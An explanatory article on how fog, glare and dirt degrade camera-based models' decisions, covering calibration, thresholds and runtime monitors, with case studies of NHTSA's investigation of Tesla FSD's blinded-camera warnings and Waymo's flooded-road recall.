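# Keeping a deployed model's decisions reliable when lighting, weather or dirt changes its input

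## How a change in the surroundings reaches a model's decision

Cars, drones, security systems and wildlife surveys use models that turn camera images into decisions. Such a model learns from example images, and its makers check it on more images of the same sort before they put it to work. Outdoors, the images then change. Fog drains the contrast, low sun washes out part of the frame, darkness adds noise, mud covers a corner of the lens. An environmental perturbation is a change of this kind, in the surroundings or on the sensor, that alters the model's input without anyone intending an attack. (A large separate literature deals with intended attacks, in which someone computes a small alteration that fools a particular model.)

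The resulting mismatch is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to build or calibrate a model and the data it now receives. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) distinguish several forms of it in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. A delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime pictures faces covariate shift when it flies at night, because the images look different but the relation between an image and its correct answer stays the same. A pedestrian detector faces label shift when it is used in a country with more people on the streets, because "pedestrian" is the correct answer more often there. Fog, glare and dirt mostly cause covariate shift.

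Sinha and colleagues argue more broadly that analysis should go beyond the drop in a model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, because the model is one part of a machine. Its outputs move the machine, and that movement determines what the camera records next.

### A pedestrian in fog

Suppose a car with a forward camera drives into a fog bank, and a pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead.

The first stage is sensing. Fog weakens the light from the pedestrian on its way to the camera and adds scattered light of its own. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) uses the standard formula, in which an object at distance z keeps a fraction e^(−3.912 z/V) of its contrast. V is the visibility, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. The pedestrian keeps 14% at a visibility of 60 metres, but only 0.04% at 15 metres. A camera that records brightness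 in 256 steps cannot register 0.04%, because even a full black-to-white difference shrinks to about a tenth of one step.

The next stage is detecting that conditions have changed. A runtime monitor checks a model while it runs and signals when its output may be unreliable. It might measure image contrast, compare camera data with radar data, or track the model's confidence. Many systems have no runtime monitor, so they skip this stage.

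Then the system decides whether the image contains a pedestrian, and acts by braking, slowing down, or handing control to a driver. Last, the fog clears and the car has to return to normal. This stage gets little attention, but a car that returns to normal at the first gap may meet the next patch of fog at full speed, while waiting too long could leave it needlessly cautious for the rest of the day.

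### Scores, thresholds and calibration

The model in this example is an object detector. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score from 0 (least confident) to 1 (most confident). The system acts only on boxes whose score reaches the decision threshold. A miss is a pedestrian without such a box, and a false alarm is a "pedestrian" box that reaches the threshold but has no pedestrian in it.

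Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a false alarm may cause a needless slowdown, while a miss may cause a collision. They add that a miss leaves no record while the system is running. A car can log every box it produced but not the people it failed to find, so engineers have to estimate the miss rate beforehand on labelled images.

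A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, predictions with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025, *Beyond Overconfidence*). "Calibration" also means using held-out data to set a threshold that meets a stated error rate. The table here uses invented numbers for a detector that outputs 1,000 boxes on clear days and 1,000 in fog, with the same spread of scores.

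| Stated confidence | Boxes | Share correct, clear days | Share correct, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between the stated and observed values in each row, weighted by the row's share of the boxes. For the clear days it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.006. For fog it is 0.145. The scores in fog overstate how often the boxes are correct.

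The calibration error doesn't count pedestrians for whom the detector drew no box. It can also be zero when the scores give no help in telling good boxes from bad. A detector could achieve this by giving every clear-day box a score of 0.748, the overall share of those boxes that are correct. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case of this second problem in practice, a model that answers questions about driving scenes with fairly low calibration error but whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. For another model in the same tests, image corruption changed accuracy only moderately but weakened that separation much more.

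### Distorted scores and lost information

Fog can harm a detector in two ways that a driver could not tell apart. In an invented example, a detector scores five pedestrians and five patches of background. Thin fog halves every score. In thick fog, three pedestrians score the same as in thin fog, the fourth scores almost zero, and the detector draws no box around the fifth.

| | Clear | Thin fog | Thick fog |
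|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66 | 0.46, 0.44, 0.40, 0.37, 0.33 | 0.46, 0.44, 0.40, 0.06, no box |
| Background | 0.40, 0.32, 0.22, 0.14, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.16, 0.11, 0.07, 0.04 | 0.20, 0.16, 0.11, 0.07, 0.04 |
| Threshold 0.50 | 0 misses, 0 false alarms | 5 misses, 0 false alarms | 5 misses, 0 false alarms |
| Threshold 0.25 | 0 misses, 2 false alarms | 0 misses, 0 false alarms | 2 misses, 0 false alarms |
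| Threshold 0.05 | 0 misses, 5 false alarms | 0 misses, 4 false alarms | 1 miss, 4 false alarms |

At the old threshold of 0.50, the model misses five pedestrians in both the thin and the thick fog. The thin fog distorts the scores, but the pedestrians still score higher than all the background, so lowering the threshold to 0.25 recovers all five. That threshold raises two false alarms once the sky clears, which is why the return to normal counts as a stage. In the thick fog, information is missing from the image, so a threshold low enough to detect four of the pedestrians also raises four false alarms, and no threshold recovers the fifth.

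In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added synthetic fog at ten densities to videos of drones filmed from the ground, changing nothing else in the frames. A detector trained on clear images found 91.9% of the drones in clear air and 38.2% at the third-lightest density. Its remaining bounding boxes were still in the right place. The researchers conclude that fog lowers contrast until the detector's confidence falls below the threshold, so it stops reporting drones that are still there.

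Lower scores cannot explain the whole effect. Average precision, the standard metric for detectors, covers all score thresholds, so it would not have changed if the fog had only lowered the scores without changing their order. At the same fog density, it fell from 0.567 to 0.188, so the fog must also have made the detector rank some background above drones or stop drawing boxes around some drones.

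A second model, trained on equal parts clear and foggy images, scored 0.463 on those frames. The frames therefore still contained information about the drones that the first model could not use. In the thickest fog, the second model scored only 0.093, against 0.022 for the first. This is consistent with the fog having removed the information, although one model's failure does not prove that no other model could succeed. Training on foggy images also lowered average precision on clear images, to 0.515.

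Fauzan and Surya come closer to a proof, because they included a blank grey image as a control. They showed 1,000 photographs with simulated fog to five small vision-language models (models that answer questions about pictures) with two to five billion parameters, and asked which of four objects was inside a red box. One of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, answered 99% of the questions correctly on clean images, 74% when visibility was 15.6 metres, and 25% when it was 3.9 metres. Random guessing would also give 25%, and the model's result on the blank image was the same.

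Its average confidence was still 0.81 at the murkiest setting and 0.82 on the blank image. Four of the five models behaved this way, with averages between 0.68 and 0.84 when nothing remained to recognise. A monitor that relies on a drop in confidence would therefore miss the problem in these models. Including an answer that said the image was too unclear to decide gave a better signal, and these four models chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions at 7.8 metres. When "I don't know" replaced that answer, Qwen3-VL-2B's rate fell from 85% to 53%. The study tested only models of up to five billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better on all of this.

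When an object is no longer visible in the image, information about it must come from another source, such as radar. In tests for *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026), a camera system's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 at best, fell to 0.04 in fog. Two radar versions stayed above 0.44 in every kind of weather tested.

### From 2019 to current models

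Much of the vocabulary for measuring this damage comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including fog and snow, at five severities to the test photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. A model's score is its error on ImageNet-C relative to that of AlexNet, an older network whose score is set at 100. ResNet-50, a standard model of the time, scored 76.7. Most of that improvement came from better accuracy on clean pictures, since the extra errors caused by corruption had hardly shrunk from AlexNet to the ResNet models.

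By August 2025 a simple classifier on top of *DINOv3* (2025), a vision model with seven billion parameters, had brought the figure down to 19.6. That is a very large improvement. It does not settle the matter for fog, because Fauzan and Surya worked out what the fog in ImageNet-C amounts to in metres, and the most severe level corresponds to a visibility of about 55. Even their small models stayed within five percentage points of their clean accuracy there. They broke down at 12 to 16 metres, a range the benchmark never enters. (These distances rest on an estimated depth for each photograph.)

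Other recent results are less encouraging than the benchmark figure. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined six large models from OpenAI and Meta. They found that ordinary edits, such as a change in brightness or contrast, shift a model's internal description of an image enough to lower classification accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that models with more parameters are not consistently more robust.

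In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Average precision dropped by up to 62.9%, with the largest drop at night. They attribute the drop to the weather alone, but the bad-weather pictures come from a different collection, so differences in cameras and streets also contribute to it.

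Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested image classifiers under 80 distortions and found that accuracy fell and calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, worsened with it. They also tested temperature scaling, which rescales a model's outputs by one constant fitted on held-out data. This worked on clean images, but calibration error rose as the distortion grew. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks kept the error lower.

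Six years later, Hekler and colleagues found that newer classifiers had the opposite problem on clean images, where they were less confident than their accuracy justified. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancelled and calibration improved in bad conditions. This improvement is more luck than robustness, and correcting the clean-image error can undo it. For EVA, one of the newer models, temperature scaling left the calibration error 0.034 higher than no correction did at the greatest corruption severity. A correction that engineers fit in clear conditions is therefore still not safe to use in fog.

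### Setting a threshold by ranks

Engineers can set a threshold from the order of a detector's scores even when the scores cannot be taken at face value. Suppose they have collected scores for 99 pedestrians on earlier drives, and a hundredth pedestrian appears. Assume the hundred cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. If there are no ties and the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the new pedestrian's score is equally likely to be in any of the hundred positions.

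If the threshold is the fifth-lowest of the 99 old scores, the model misses the new pedestrian only when the new score falls below that threshold. The new score is then among the five lowest of all 100, which has a 5 in 100 chance of happening. In general, with n old scores and the threshold at the k-th lowest, the chance of a miss is k/(n + 1). To stay within a tolerated miss rate α, engineers use the largest whole number k that does not exceed α(n + 1). For a 5% rate, they need at least 19 old scores, because with fewer, α(n + 1) is less than 1 and k must be at least 1.

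Conformal calibration is a family of methods that set a threshold from held-out cases and guarantee an error rate as long as those cases and new ones are exchangeable. Conformal risk control extends the idea to average losses, such as the fraction of objects missed in an image. The guarantee does not depend on how good the detector is or what its scores mean, but a poor detector will get a low threshold and raise many false alarms.

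The guarantee on the miss rate assumes that calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, and fog breaks that assumption. In the invented example, every pedestrian scores lower in thin fog than any pedestrian does in clear air, so a threshold set on clear days for a nominal miss rate of 5% would miss every pedestrian in fog. Adding some fog to the calibration data may not fix this. If 5 in 100 calibration pedestrians stood in fog, a threshold could miss all five and still meet the 5% rate overall.

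Taylor and colleagues note that weather also persists for minutes, so a foggy frame is not a random draw from a mixed pool. Sinha and colleagues make the same point about a vehicle that is trained on many kinds of weather shuffled together but meets only one on a given trip. Calibrating on fog alone fixes this mismatch, provided the system can tell that it is in fog, but it cannot restore lost information. Pedestrians without a box rank lowest, and once five of the 99 have no box, no threshold can deliver a 5% miss rate.

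### Acting on the change

The threshold is one of six things that a system or its engineers can change. The system can adjust the sensor's settings, for example by using a longer exposure at night. It can clean or restore the image. It can also change the controller, the part that turns detections into steering and braking, so that the car drives more slowly or switches to a fallback. A fallback is a simpler or more cautious behaviour that takes over when the main model is not trusted. One aircraft switches to a fallback when its camera gives misleading images. Engineers can replace or retrain the model, or narrow the operating domain, which is the set of places, times and conditions in which the system may run, so that the car does not enter fog.

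These measures address different kinds of damage. A new threshold helps only with distorted scores. Software that stretches contrast can make faint traces usable, but only where the camera recorded some difference. New sensor settings act before the loss occurs and may prevent it. Slowing down lets the car get closer before it has to decide. In the same fog, the pedestrian who kept 0.04% of the contrast at 30 metres keeps about 7% at 10 metres, so a car slow enough to stop within 10 metres can wait for a better image. Sinha and colleagues list getting a machine to avoid conditions its model handles badly among the open research problems in robotics.

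A correct alarm helps only if it comes early enough for the car to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which takes 18.75 metres. If the monitor averages over half a second of video before it signals, the car covers another 7.5 metres and stops after 26.25 metres. If it averages over a full second, to avoid raising the alarm at every brief patch of mist, the car needs 33.75 metres and cannot stop before reaching the pedestrian.

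An alarm can also arrive in time and have no effect, because it is only written to a log file or because nobody decided beforehand what the response should be. Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot has to do something at every moment, even while its monitor indicates that the model is unreliable, so they want engineers to design the monitor, the decision rule and the fallback together. The fallback needs its own checks, because a drone that lands whenever its confidence drops may land on a busy road. Other alarms, such as Tesla's warnings about blinded cameras, leave the response to a driver, who has to notice the message and react in the distance that remains.

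## Tesla's warnings about blinded cameras

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD perceives the road only through cameras, and a runtime monitor is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired them and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, calls this monitor the degradation detection system. NHTSA has been investigating crashes in poor visibility since October 2024, and its main concern now is that the warning came too late or not at all.

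### From radar to cameras alone

Tesla's cars used to carry a forward radar as well as cameras. Radar waves pass through fog and dust that block visible light, and sun glare does not affect them. Tesla began leaving the radar out in May 2021, according to *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) by Electrek, an electric vehicle news site whose editor has long criticised that decision. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended it in messages to the editor. He conceded that cameras with a high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than information.

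The argument has some merit in clear weather. When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose between them, and a radar reading that misidentifies an overhead sign as an obstacle can make a car brake unnecessarily. The argument is weaker once the camera is blinded, because a noisy radar reading may then be the only information about the road ahead.

According to NHTSA, Tesla developed the degradation detection system when it began moving from radar to cameras in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system could warn the driver that the cameras were failing, but it could not supply the information they had lost.

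On 28 November 2023, a Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian near Rimrock, Arizona. Fortune (2024) identifies the car as a 2021 model. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the victim, 71-year-old Johna Story, had stepped out of a vehicle to help direct traffic around cars whose drivers had already crashed in blinding sun. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the parties later settled on undisclosed terms.

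Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers about 2.4 million vehicles and four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. Besides the Arizona crash, Notebookcheck lists collisions with other cars in California in January 2024 and Virginia in March, and a crash in Ohio in May that caused a minor injury.

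On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed that evaluation, PE24031, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that an engineering analysis involves deeper technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers, and is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

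NHTSA also redefined the problem between the two investigations. In 2024 it described a failure of the system's controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In 2026 it described a failure to detect when the cameras were impaired and to warn the driver in time, which is a separate issue from how well FSD drives in fog.

### What NHTSA found in the crashes

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA reports these findings in two documents titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), one closing its preliminary evaluation and the other opening its engineering analysis.

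Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed crashes beyond the original four. In each of these, FSD either lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it. The monitor that should have caught the driving model's weakness also failed, giving either no warning or one too late for the driver to react.

If the monitor and the driving model depend on the same cameras, and perhaps on similar training images, glare that hides a car from the driving model can also mislead the monitor. This is worse than two independent faults because both systems can fail together. The small vision-language models that Fauzan and Surya tested had the same weakness, since their confidence stayed high on a blank grey image.

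Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the updated monitor "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. An alert half a second earlier would count as an effect, so the update would not necessarily have prevented those three crashes. Tesla did not identify a likely effect in the other six, though this doesn't rule out a benefit in other situations. NHTSA's concern covers the system "as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

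Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles cannot show how often the monitor fails. Investigators look at crashes, and a driver who responds to a good warning usually avoids one, so the sample leaves out most of the monitor's successes. It may also leave out failures. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA was also looking at six more recent incidents. The nine crashes do show that the monitor fails in ordinary conditions such as low sun, and that the failure can leave a driver almost no time to react.

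### The warning as a series of intervals

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The questions turn the vague complaint of a late warning into something measurable. For each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, NHTSA asks for four intervals. The table lists them with invented values for a car whose cameras are losing sight of the road in glare.

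| Interval | Starts when | Ends when | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The obscurity comes into view | The system recognises it | 1.5 s |
| Decision | The system recognises it | The system decides to stay engaged or disengage | 0.5 s |
| Alert | The system recognises it | The driver receives an alert | 1.0 s |
| Handover | The driver receives an alert | The system disengages | 2.0 s |

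The decision and alert intervals both start at recognition, so they overlap and should not be added. The driver receives the alert after 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 seconds. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a stopped vehicle is 150 metres ahead when the glare begins, and the cameras never detect the vehicle. The driver relies on FSD, reacts only to the alert, and needs two seconds to start braking at 5 metres per second squared.

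The car covers 112.5 metres in the 4.5 seconds before it brakes. It needs another 62.5 metres to stop but has only 37.5, so it hits the stopped vehicle at about 57 km/h. If the system had alerted the driver one second earlier, at the moment of recognition, the car would have stopped just as it reached the vehicle. If the alert comes immediately before impact, as in some of NHTSA's crashes, the driver has no time to brake and the car hits at 90 km/h.

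NHTSA also asks what the car itself does before it disengages, such as braking or slowing down. In the example, this matters as much as the alert. If the car slows at 2 metres per second squared from the moment of recognition and nothing else changes, it is down to 19 metres per second when the driver brakes, and it stops about 10 metres short of the obstacle. Poor visibility alone can trigger this slowing, so the car doesn't need to detect the obstacle.

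NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. In those conditions, the first interval in this sequence never ends, so alerting quickly after detection does not help. For each crashed car, the agency asks how many alerts were visual, how many were visual with sound, and how many never reached the driver. It also asks how much time passed between the last alert and the crash.

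The agency defines reduced visibility narrowly, as conditions the vehicle "cannot clear". This excludes ordinary rain that wipers remove and darkness that headlights overcome. The agency adds in a footnote that changing the exposure, which happens before the image reaches the model, may deal with some light shining into the camera.

A driver who supervises FSD properly does not need to wait for the alert, because the driver can see the fog too. This is the best argument against drawing strong conclusions from the intervals. But the driver cannot tell by looking at the fog how much it has impaired the cameras. A haze that hardly bothers a person may hide a distant car from the model, and a film of dirt in front of a camera may be invisible from the driver's seat. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's ability was impaired, or that they were responsible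 for stepping in.

The agency is also examining what drivers might have learned about the system's limits from advertising. It lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each one implies more capability than FSD has. One is that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to take over when the view turns white, so an alert has to overcome that belief before the driver will react.

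A cabin camera in Tesla's cars tracks the driver's face and eyes to check that the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Many drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so the car may lose this check just when glare impairs its road-facing cameras.

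### Thresholds, false alarms and a quieter alert

The degradation detection system raises an alert when its confidence score for impaired vision reaches a threshold. NHTSA asks Tesla for the threshold for each alert, and for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and cases where the system correctly raised no alert. The request covers two versions of the system, which Tesla calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker.

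All four counts are needed because cameras are rarely impaired. In a hypothetical test, a car drives for 10,000 minutes with clear cameras and 100 minutes with impaired ones, and the monitor issues at most one alarm a minute.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired minutes with an alarm | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Clear minutes with an alarm | 500 of 10,000 | 50 of 10,000 |
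| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 58% |

A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99% of these minutes, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a monitor. The low threshold catches nearly all the impaired minutes, but five out of six alarms are false, and drivers who hear that many false alarms learn to ignore them. The high threshold makes alarms credible but misses 30 impaired minutes instead of 5. Any threshold involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed impairments, though a better monitor would make it less severe.

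The choice is harder when an alarm also slows the car, because braking hard on a motorway for a shadow or a harmless patch of haze can cause a rear-end collision. NHTSA asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false braking or slowdowns related to poor visibility. For each change, it asks for the method, such as a new threshold or more training data, and whether reducing false alarms also increased misses. These changes may have made FSD safer overall, but they may also have removed some justified braking in glare. Only by comparing counts of false alarms and misses from before and after the changes can anyone tell which effect was larger.

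NHTSA also asks how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test each monitor, and requests ten random examples of every condition that should trigger it. A monitor can score very well overall and still fail in dust if its test set contained hardly any dust images.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime that came with it. NHTSA wants Tesla's reasons and any study of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they should step in.

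The old alert may have sounded too often and annoyed people, but Tesla has not made its reason for the change public. If false alarms were the problem, a quieter alert would make them less annoying without changing any count in the table above, but it would also make correct alarms easier to miss. A driver looking at a phone or out of the side window can hear a chime, but would miss a yellow message until they looked at the screen. In the timing example, a driver who notices the message one second later has travelled another 25 metres. Tests that only check whether the monitor issued an alert would not detect this difference.

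### Direct photon counting

Tesla's main technical answer to glare applies at an earlier stage than the alert. On the company's April 2025 earnings call, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asked how cars with only cameras would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that Tesla uses what he called direct photon counting, so glare does not blind the camera and "you can drive pretty much straight at the sun".

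A camera's sensor measures how much light falls on each pixel. An image signal processor normally converts these measurements into a picture that looks natural to people, compressing the range of brightness. Tesla skips this step and gives the model the sensor's measurements. If a sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness and the processor turns everything above 3,600 pure white, a pale lorry at level 3,700 vanishes from the picture against a sky at 3,900, but the measurements still differ by 200 levels.

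This could plausibly recover information that the processing discards, but not information that the sensor never recorded. A pixel that the sun has driven to its maximum gives the same reading whatever is in front of it. A dirty windscreen also scatters light, which mixes with light from the scene before reaching the sensor. Software may correct for some of this, but it cannot recover differences hidden by noise.

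Fog shows the limit more clearly. In the first section's example, a pedestrian 30 metres away at a visibility of 15 metres kept 0.04% of the contrast, far too little for a picture with 256 levels. On a scale of 4,096 levels, a full black-to-white difference would shrink to about 1.6 levels, which the sensor could in principle register. But light arrives at random, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, from one frame to the next. That is 25 times the pedestrian's remaining contrast. The software would have to average over more than 600 pixels to make the noise as small as the signal.

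Musk made the broader claim on the call that the system can see in fog as well as people can, and probably slightly better than the average person. He gave no measurements for fog or glare. He also said the system could see in "what appears to be the blackest of night". In October 2026 the Swedish news site Dagens PS reported in *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* that Musk had acknowledged difficulty in identifying small animals on dark roads.

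NHTSA asks for tests of photon counting in reduced visibility, the software and hardware versions that use it, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. It also asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds after introducing photon counting. They may need adjusting because raw measurements look different from processed pictures, so a threshold that suited the old input could produce many false alarms or misses on the new one. This change in input is a distribution shift for any component that engineers calibrated on the earlier images.

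The same analyst raised the subject again a year later, on the April 2026 earnings call. According to the Equibles transcript, a Tesla executive said that the company had changed the cameras in newer vehicles some months earlier, and that NHTSA's filing concerned older vehicles. Transport Topics later reported the opposite, that the change was to older vehicles. If newer cameras are part of the remedy, a software update may not help the older cars under investigation as much.

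Another executive said that recent software makes FSD unavailable if residue or something similar obscures a camera's view, and Musk added that the owner then has to clean the inside of the windscreen. This measure limits the conditions in which FSD operates and doesn't rely on the driver reacting quickly. It suits dirt that builds up over weeks, but a car that turns a corner into low sun is already moving, so it still has to alert the driver in time or slow down.

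### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers to the July 2026 questions were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on photon counting, individual crashes, alert design and false braking. The August deadline still applied to the questions about the four intervals, the missing chime and the monitor's error counts.

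Another of the eight postponed questions is about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla gave it to NHTSA earlier in the investigation, and the agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. NHTSA has not published the document's contents. Electrek infers from the title that it almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss. That may be right, but a title is weak evidence of what a technical document contains.

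Tesla's answers to the July questions do not appear to be public, and some may never be. When Tesla answered a follow-up question in 2025, it asked NHTSA to keep the entire reply confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists. On 20 October 2026, Digital Trends still described the engineering analysis as under way and listed no recall or closure. According to Electrek, NHTSA usually completes such an analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

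### How fast a car can go when it sees less

A car that can see only a certain distance ahead should be able to stop within it. If it travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and brakes at a constant rate a, it covers vt before the brakes act and v²/2a while they do. To stop within a visible range d, it needs

vt + v²/2a ≤ d.

Solving for v gives a highest safe speed of √(a²t² + 2ad) − at. With a reaction time t of 0.5 seconds, braking a of 5 metres per second squared and a visible range d of 46 metres, this is 19.1 metres per second, or about 69 km/h. If fog cuts the range to 23 metres, the safe speed falls to 12.9 metres per second, or about 46 km/h. Halving the range reduces the safe speed by only about a third because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

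Half a second is a reasonable figure for a car that brakes by itself. If the car has to warn a person, t includes the time to recognise the problem, issue the alert and wait for the driver to respond. The next table shows the effect of a longer t with the same braking.

| Total reaction time | Safe speed, 46 m visible | Safe speed, 23 m visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 69 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 2 s | 49 km/h | 29 km/h |
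| 3 s | 40 km/h | 23 km/h |

In this example, relying on the driver therefore lowers the safe speed more than losing half the view does, once the whole sequence takes three seconds. Slippery roads lower safe speeds further. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared, reacts in half a second and sees 46 metres can safely do only 55 km/h.

The 46-metre distance comes from UN Regulation No. 157, which sets rules for automated lane keeping in the countries that apply it. These systems drive on motorway-like roads, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must be able to take over on request. FSD requires constant supervision, and UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver-assistance systems of that kind. Neither regulation binds Tesla in the United States, where, according to Fortune, no federal regulations deal specifically with autonomous vehicles. The UN's forum for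 vehicle rules had also scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

Regulation No. 157 requires a system that drives at up to 60 km/h to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead. The formula above gives a stopping distance of about 36 metres at that speed, which leaves a margin of 10 metres. A later amendment allows speeds up to 130 km/h if the system can detect objects 150 metres ahead, and the formula gives a stopping distance of 148 metres at that speed. Because a system cannot achieve its full range in all conditions, the regulation also requires manufacturers to include ways of detecting a reduced range and responding to it, such as refusing to activate, returning control to the driver or slowing down.

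It also gives the driver far more time than the drivers in NHTSA's crashes had. When the system requests a takeover, it must keep driving and make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a controlled stop. In an ordinary takeover, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless a severe failure forces it to act sooner. A car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres in that time, over three times the required detection range. Because the driver may not take over in time to respond to something that appears within that range, the system has to keep the car at a speed from which it can stop by itself.

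The same principle could apply to a supervised system, which could slow down and alert the driver as soon as its view shortens. It would still need a good estimate of how far it can see. NHTSA asks Tesla for the maximum distance at which its sensors detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which are the values of d that such a rule would require. If a car estimated that it could see 46 metres when it could see only 23, it would calculate that 69 km/h was safe and would reach an obstacle at the edge of its real view still travelling at about 55 km/h.

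## Waymo's robotaxis on flooded roads

In the Tesla crashes, the warning came too late or not at all, but on 20 April 2026 a driverless Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected the danger ahead, slowed down, and still drove into floodwater. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides in driverless cars. This one had no passengers. The water pulled it off the road and into a creek, and Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that retrieving it took most of a day.

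Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. Lidar sends out laser light and builds a three-dimensional model of the surroundings from the reflections. A Waymo manager quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) called lidar "the most important piece of the puzzle". The additional sensors did not help here, because the fault was in what the car did after it had detected the water.

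### Slowing without stopping

Waymo described the fault in a form published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The road in San Antonio had a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, and Waymo estimates that all of them have the defect. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later.

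NHTSA writes in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the car may slow "and then drive into standing water", which raises the risk of a crash or injury. A Waymo spokesperson called the problem "an area of improvement" in a statement to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

Waymo left the form's cause field blank, so the cause has to be inferred. The car could probably have stopped. At 40 mph, with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 41 metres to stop, and this one had already slowed.

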